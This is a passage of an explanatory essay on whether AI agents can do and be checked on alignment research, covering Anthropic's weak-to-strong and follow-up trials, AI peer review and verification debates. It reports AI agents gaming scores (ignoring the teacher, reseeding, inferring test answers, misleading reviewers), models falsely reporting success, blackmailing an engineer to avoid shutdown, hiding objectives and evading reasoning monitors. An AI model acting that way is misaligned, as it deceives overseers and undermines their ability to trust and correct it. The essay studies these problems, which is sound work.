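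Unlimited submissions also helped the agents. A test score is an unbiased estimate of a method's quality only if nobody used that test to choose the method. Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and a student's true accuracy is 75%. Chance typically moves the student's score by about one percentage point, or 0.05 in PGR. If agents submit 100 equally good versions with independent errors, the luckiest will score about 2.4 points too high, which raises its PGR from 0.75 to 0.87.

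Luck on that scale may account for part of the agents' score, but it is too small to explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. Earlier work by Burns and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

The best check on the agents' score is whether their methods worked on questions they hadn't been trying to optimise. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on the chat task to maths and coding, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The method clearly works beyond the chat task, so its score there wasn't just luck.

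### What the agents came up with

One of the simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, uses the teacher's confidence. The teacher gives a probability that each of its answers is right. The method trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the teacher is more confident, then continues training it for three passes on all the examples, making smaller adjustments.

To see why this could work, suppose the teacher is right on 70% of examples in the half it is surest about and on 50% in the other half, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. A student that starts with all the examples mixed together gets a lot of noise from the beginning. If it starts with the more reliable half instead, it can first learn what people like in a reply. Later adjustments are smaller, so it is less likely to lose this when it trains on the unreliable answers.

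Any researcher could have thought of that method, but Wen and colleagues found some of the others stranger. One scores each example partly by whether the teacher gave the same answer to similar examples, with similarity measured using the strong model's internals. They could still understand all the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. In this case, Leike was right that recognising a good idea is easier than having one, though a server had already selected the ideas to check.

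### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues ran the trial in two ways, one where they gave each agent a different research direction and one where they gave the agents no directions. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes one of these directions, which was simply to combine weak-to-strong supervision with "unsupervised elicitation", a way of drawing out what a model knows without labelled answers.

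The agents without directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their PGR was still almost three times that of the two researchers, but well below 0.97.

To measure how far the ideas had narrowed, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

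Here p is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three share one other family, H falls to about 0.9 bits. If all nine work on the same family, H is zero. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed high in the team with them.

Clark concluded that people had supplied some of the variety, and thought the real question was when machines could propose good research directions themselves. This is a fair reading, but the directions were so short that writing nine of them can't have taken long. Each setting also had only one team, whose members copied from one another, so the difference between the teams could be partly due to chance.

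Agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed from an untested idea into a full experiment, while agents without one more often ran a quick, small test first. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance also failed, because many of the ideas were similar and many that sounded good didn't work.

Wen and colleagues claim that variety may matter more than taste. They point out that an elegant idea, such as estimating the probability that each of the teacher's answers is right, may do worse than simple self-training. But the team without directions did not produce variety on its own, so on this evidence someone still had to provide it.

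### Where the methods stopped working

The second method that Wen and colleagues tried on new tasks had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for programs than for maths.

A test on a production model also failed. Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* focused on this failure and reported in its headline that the results had "vanished in production".

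That headline is a little harsh. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical account gives its PGR as 0.78, well short of 0.97. The method combines the teacher's answers with the strong model's own preferences and learns when not to rely on the teacher. Sonnet 4 showed only weak preferences when the researchers asked it to choose between two replies with a single word, so the method had little signal to use. They didn't try letting the model reason before choosing.

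Both failures seem to have had a similar cause. The methods relied on the strong model's initial judgments, which weren't always useful. The agents had no reason to address this because their score depended on one strong model and one chat task. A human researcher who expected to use the method on other models might have looked for one that relied less on the strong model's judgments, or at least warned colleagues about the weakness.

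### Gaming the score

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The agents did this in several ways. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others repeated the training with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result, or worked out some of the test answers from how their scores changed.

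Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but had not predicted any of these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, and used the maths and coding tasks only to check methods that the agents had found on the chat task.

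The extra test questions from other sources didn't expose all the tricks either. Some patterns in the maths and coding data also appeared in these harder questions, so a method that exploited those patterns did well on both.

A contestant who finds a shortcut that the jury missed rightly gets full marks, so training on competition problems rewards a system for finding any valid route to the answer. In the trial, ignoring the teacher was a clever way to judge maths solutions, but researchers learned nothing from it about how to supervise a stronger model. Skill at finding unexpected routes to a high score is very useful if the score measures the right thing, but if it doesn't, a more skilful system may simply be better at producing worthless results.

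Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing measures, and this experience supports their view. They carefully prepared three tasks, but two turned out to be unsuitable for agents to optimise.

### Ten more alignment problems

In August, Anthropic published a larger trial, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one chip.

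The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, then combined the shares with a geometric mean:

score = (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)^(1/n)

The score is the geometric mean of the shares, so shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. If any share is zero, the score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

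This design addressed several weaknesses of the April trial. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on the hidden benchmark, and the methods that the researchers tested on larger models worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, when agents could optimise only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so a high score on a single benchmark was a poor guide to the behaviour it was meant to measure.

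Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with AI safety research experience to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic gives deception as an example. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But those proposals varied a lot. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, so at least one person came much closer to the agents than the average suggests.

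The people also had to write down an idea without seeing it tested, while the agents got scores for about 150 methods per problem. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either damaged the model's general abilities or failed to improve its behaviour overall. The people who proposed them would have learned this from one or two test runs. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, but they think it supports having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results.

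The August trial complicates Clark's point about directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by people and let the agents choose where to start in another 30, and found no difference in performance. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Agents that explored more kinds of method didn't get better scores. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

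One explanation is that the agents got their research taste from the published literature. Before each run, four other agents wrote a survey of existing methods, and the main agents mostly improved on approaches that researchers already favoured. In a test on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each condition was run only once. If this explanation is right, agents should do worse on new problems, where nobody has yet worked out which approaches are promising.

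Chen and colleagues made two other agents keep proposing methods until a language model judged one sufficiently novel. The new methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In separate tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations to look for bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Cheating was less of a problem than in April. Monitors found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed proposals. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

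Another experiment tested whether a model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model.

This went much better than the attempt with Sonnet 4 in April. But Sonnet 5 was choosing data to raise the Petri score, so the score is weaker evidence here than in the experiments on small models, where it served as an independent test. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten, and the trial didn't check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

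### Agents as interpretability researchers

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an academic test from September, gave agents less feedback. It covered interpretability, the part of alignment research aimed at understanding what happens inside a model. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as cats or Portuguese text.

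In each task, an agent had to find the feature for a given concept among 131,072 candidates in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. For Portuguese, it might write sentences in Portuguese and English sentences about Portuguese, then look for a feature that responds only to the first group. Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times.

Tan and colleagues scored the chosen features in three ways and compared them with features chosen by experts.

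| What the score measures | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, compared with other features | 75 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 93 | 99 |
| How much it pushes the model towards the concept when a researcher turns it up | 31 | 58 |
| Average of the three scores | 66 | 86 |

A different agent came first on each of the three measures, and Kimi K3 had the best average. On the third measure, steering, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how much the output expressed the concept. The best agent's features raised that rating by about 1.3 points, and the experts' features raised it by about 2.3.

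The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that goes with a concept, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model does. Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed sensible comparisons but misread their own measurements. Competition results reveal little about this weakness, because olympiad contestants don't have measurements to interpret.

However, the agents could only see which features responded to their texts and couldn't try steering with a feature before they submitted it. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection that people had put together for steering. The agents in this test and the people in Anthropic's August trial both did badly at something they couldn't test, while the agents in Anthropic's trials, which could see their scores, did very well.

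### How much the task resembled a competition problem

The April trial resembled a competition in many ways but differed in some important ones. This table compares the trial with an olympiad problem and with the earlier question of whether a new model is honest.

| | Olympiad problem | Weak-to-strong trial | Is this new model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the question precise | A jury | Researchers | Nobody has yet |
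| Whether a good solution was known to exist | Yes | No | No |
| How people judge an answer | A marking scheme, once | A server, as often as the agents like | Experts weigh the evidence |
| What the work involves | Reasoning | Reasoning and many experiments | Experiments and judgement about what they mean |
| Whether the answer must work elsewhere | No | Yes, but the score hardly measured this | Yes |

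A programming contest resembles this trial more closely than an olympiad does, because contestants can often submit a program, see that it fails and try again. But the agents also had to decide which experiments to run, interpret noisy results and build on one another's work over several days, and nobody knew beforehand whether a PGR above 0.9 was possible. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4.6 had these research skills when a reliable score was available.

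The trial provides little evidence about whether competition skill predicts research results. All nine agents ran on the same model, so there was no variation in competition scores to compare with their results. Testing this would require repeating the trial with models that differ in competition skill but are otherwise about equally capable.

Tan and colleagues did compare several models. The models' ranking on the test had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking on a general index of AI capability. General ability alone could explain this correlation, so it is little evidence about competition skill in particular.

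The trial also began after people had done some of the hardest research. Bowkis and colleagues place it in the early stage of automation, where people set the targets. They give inventing weak-to-strong supervision and PGR as an example of what agents would do in the later stage. In 2023, people had to come up with the ideas that a small model could stand in for people and that the gap between two models could be turned into a score. Raising that score from 0.23 to 0.97 does not show that an agent could have come up with either idea.

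Chen and colleagues partly answer the broader worry that Bowkis and colleagues raise about errors that people fail to notice. They argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works, but they accept that their results may not extend to research without such benchmarks. The argument is reasonable, though somebody still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

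*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) examined how well agents can take over creating benchmarks. It found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that agents were not good enough at finding reward hacks. A laboratory that had agents both design and optimise the measures would therefore still need people to look for the kinds of cheating that surprised Wen and colleagues in April.

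## Can people check alignment research done by AI?

In Anthropic's trials, a server or a set of benchmarks scored every method, and people still had to disqualify some high scorers. Most alignment research has no such score, so an AI system's skill is useful to a laboratory only if someone can tell its good work from its bad. Suppose agents produce a hundred findings and ninety are right. A laboratory that can spot the ten mistakes can build on the other ninety findings. If it can't spot them, and they fall at random, a decision that needs seven of the findings to be true has slightly less than an even chance of being sound.

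### A proof, an experiment and a safety argument

Proofs are the easiest of these to check, because Lean can do most of the checking, as it did for many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Even an unreliable prover is useful when its proofs can be checked this way, because its failures waste only computing time.

Few questions about alignment can be settled by formal proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives one reason. A system that only answers questions starts to act once someone puts it in a loop that asks it what to do next and carries out its answers. A proof about the original system may not cover what it does in the loop.

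Experiments are harder to check, but other people can repeat them. If an agent reports that a training method halves how often a model flatters its users, a second team can train a fresh copy and count again. This catches lucky results and, if the team writes its own code, most bugs. It won't reveal whether the test measures something other than flattery. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea.

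An argument that a future system will be safe can't rely on that kind of correction. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "overall safety assessment" for an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. Nobody can safely run the most direct test, which would be to put the model where it could do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to combine indirect evidence instead, and they can combine it incorrectly even when every piece is correct.

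For example, suppose researchers run ten experiments to check a new model for scheming, and beforehand they think it is as likely to be scheming as not. An honest model would pass every experiment, while a scheming one would have a one in three chance of passing each. If the experiments are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in 59,000 attempts, so ten passes would almost rule scheming out.

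Now suppose that all ten experiments rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance it is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every time. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9%. A hundred more experiments based on the same assumption would hardly change that probability. Agents can produce these experiments quickly, and agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

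### Whether judging is easier than doing

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Jason Wei gives sudoku puzzles and Instagram as examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

Leike's plans rely on the same asymmetry. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he defended combining training on human feedback, AI help for human evaluators, and automated alignment research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claimed that evaluation is easier than generation in "academic research, including alignment research", though he accepted that there are exceptions elsewhere. For example, it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature.

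Paul Christiano took the same side in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. He agreed that powerful AI systems might well end up "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". But he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment research well enough to rely on them. His reason was that in practical research and development, verifying a solution is usually much easier than generating one.

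The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks his outlook differs from Christiano's mainly on whether verification is easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he wrote that if it is, then "delegation is fundamentally viable in some deep, general sense". Wentworth doubts that verification is easy, and sees his own house as full of goods whose flaws he didn't notice when he bought them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see. Similarly, rewarding AI systems for research that looks good would do little to discourage errors that reviewers can't see.

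Instagram can also illustrate his side, because anyone can see that the site loads, but not that its code is free of security holes. OpenSSL's whole purpose is security, yet its maintainers released it without noticing the flaws disclosed in 2026.

One reader objected that Wentworth had shown that some properties are hard to verify, but not that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that even one property that nobody can verify is "a blocking issue for outsourcing alignment" if people can't survive a system that lacks it. Others have answered that a customer can notice what is wrong with a product and ask for a better one without being able to recognise a perfect one. That works for flaws that show up in use, provided that the first failure isn't a catastrophe.

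The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Leike and Christiano compare the effort of checking research with the effort of doing it, while Wentworth and Yudkowsky care about the errors that remain after checking. If a referee spends a day on a paper that took a year to write and catches nine of its ten mistakes, checking took far less effort than the research, but the remaining mistake could still ruin a safety argument.

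Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. One reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's original proposal, objected that "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a system's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can spot 80. If developers train the system on the reviewers' approval until those 80 disappear, its work is much better, but the reviewers can't find any of the 20 remaining errors and may well conclude that there are none.

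Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Such a mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it.

### How much reviewers catch

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* reports that when researchers carried out the ideas Si and colleagues had collected, experts' scores for effectiveness fell by 1.9 points out of ten for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ones. Nobody can correct a misjudged safety argument by running a similar test.

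Experts check research better when they can examine the finished work and the material behind it. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on AI research for about $1,120 each. Thirteen were on AI safety and alignment, which was not among the nine topics its developers had started it with. The developers recruited 55 reviewers, who assessed 140 of the papers with access to the code, logs and raw data.

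The average paper scored 3.2 out of 10, and acceptance required a 6. Sixteen papers scored at least 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two scored that high. Reviewers reported integrity problems, such as invented results or methods that didn't match the code, in 28% of the papers. Nobody knows how many problems reviewers missed, because there was no complete list of the errors.

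An automated reviewer gave the same system's papers an average of 5.0. Fabricated papers can also fool automated reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of such papers under the conditions most favourable to the deception.

The finished paper is often not enough to show whether AI-run research is sound. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. Both tended to choose which experiments to report by looking at results on the test data. If a system runs twenty versions and reports only the one that happened to score best, the paper can look the same as one that reports a single attempt. An AI auditor that read only the papers told flawed projects from sound ones with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. With the logs and code,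 its accuracy rose to 74%. In a later version of the study, the figures were 54% and 82%.

The same problem affects people who approve an agent's work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because the bugs were in code the people hadn't seen.

Researchers can find out what reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all eleven together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and none of the reviews raised the issue.

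Pooling the systems' reviews clearly helped, but it would have helped more if they had missed different errors. Given how many errors each system missed, the chance of any error getting past all eleven would have been only about 1.5% if their misses had been independent. Some errors were evidently hard for all of them. Litvak didn't test human reviewers or count false alarms, which matter because the systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments.

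Human reviewers seem to differ more than AI reviewers in what they notice. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from Nature and its sister journals, some written by the journals' reviewers and some by AI. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and backed by evidence 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But two AI reviewers raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. A laboratory that replaced three human reviewers with three AI systems might therefore get better individual reviews but overlook more problems overall.

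The AI reviewers also exaggerated minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports the same weakness at a large AI conference. Authors and reviewers there preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found them poor at judging which problems mattered most. So AI reviewers may be better at finding a bug in an alignment experiment than at telling whether the bug undermines the experiment's conclusion.

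### People judging with AI help

Leike expects AI to help people evaluate research, but the help can mislead them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI assistance for people checking facts in cases where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's verdict didn't raise their overall accuracy, because they followed it when it was wrong as well as when it was right. When they saw only the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on cases the AI would have judged correctly and didn't fall on the others.

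*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and had no clear effect when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the AI's answer, showed less sign of relying on it too much. But on questions the AI got right, they did about eight percentage points worse than people with no help. This is discouraging for proposals to check alignment research by breaking it into small pieces, though the questions weren't about alignment.

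Deciding in advance what an agent may do seems to help more than reading its report afterwards. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared two ways of using the same AI model for social science research. When agents did everything, 72% of projects had a critical failure. The rate fell to 16% when ordinary software handled the data and statistics and people made decisions at three fixed points. A smaller follow-up suggested that both changes contributed. An alignment laboratory could organise its experiments this way, but ordinary software can't decide what the results imply about a new model.

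### Better scores without better behaviour

Even a careful reviewer with all the logs will be misled if a test no longer measures what it is meant to. Anthropic had found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by having Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas and training Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%.

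The problem was larger than those figures suggest. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test "did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated auditing metrics", which are separate checks that the training hadn't targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

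They then trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This lowered the misbehaviour rate as much as training on cases like the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Because the two methods did about equally well on the original test, an agent rewarded for its score on that test would have had no reason to prefer training on advice, however good it was at raising scores.

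A separate check can do a lot to keep automated research reliable. In Anthropic's August trial, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the best methods also worked on it. But someone has to choose the check, and it stops being separate once agents start optimising for it. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in untested situations.

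They succeeded with advice and ethical reasoning, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, since some methods can generalise well even if most don't. A laboratory that receives a new method from an agent therefore can't assume that it will generalise well.

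### Mistaken researchers and misleading ones

The difficulty discussed so far is that an honest researcher can be wrong without anyone noticing. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set aside another danger, raised by Carlsmith, that a scheming system could sabotage its research or withhold effort. Anthropic gives the examples of a model intentionally inserting bugs into code or designing flawed experiments.

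Honest error and deliberate sabotage call for different remedies. More skill should help an honest researcher make fewer mistakes, and a second researcher may catch those that remain. But more skill also makes deception harder to detect if a system is trying to mislead, and a second copy of that system might support the first. Some behaviour falls between error and sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. A laboratory couldn't have trusted either model's reported results without checking them, though neither finding means that the model had a long-term plan.

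Competition scores measure ability, and a simple calculation shows why they reveal so little about trustworthiness:

odds of misleading after the score = odds before × (chance of that score if misleading / chance of that score if trustworthy)

A jury checks every line of an olympiad proof, so a system can't gain anything by cheating. A misleading system would also have a reason to do well, because a high score might get it more responsibility. It would therefore be about as likely to score a perfect 42 as a trustworthy system of equal ability. If a laboratory thought there was a 5% chance that a system would mislead it, a perfect score should leave that estimate at 5%.

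A competition score can still help, because it puts a lower limit on what the system can do. If a system solves very hard competition problems but fails at easier mathematics in a safety project, it may be withholding effort. This gap is weak evidence unless the two tasks are very similar, since an honest system may also be much better at competitions than at research.

A laboratory can learn more by investigating the model directly. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports that three of four teams discovered this objective without being told what it was, using methods such as examining the model's internal features and searching its training data. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the model was less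 capable than the ones laboratories now want to use for research.

Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to catch deception, but Lindsey warns that it may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
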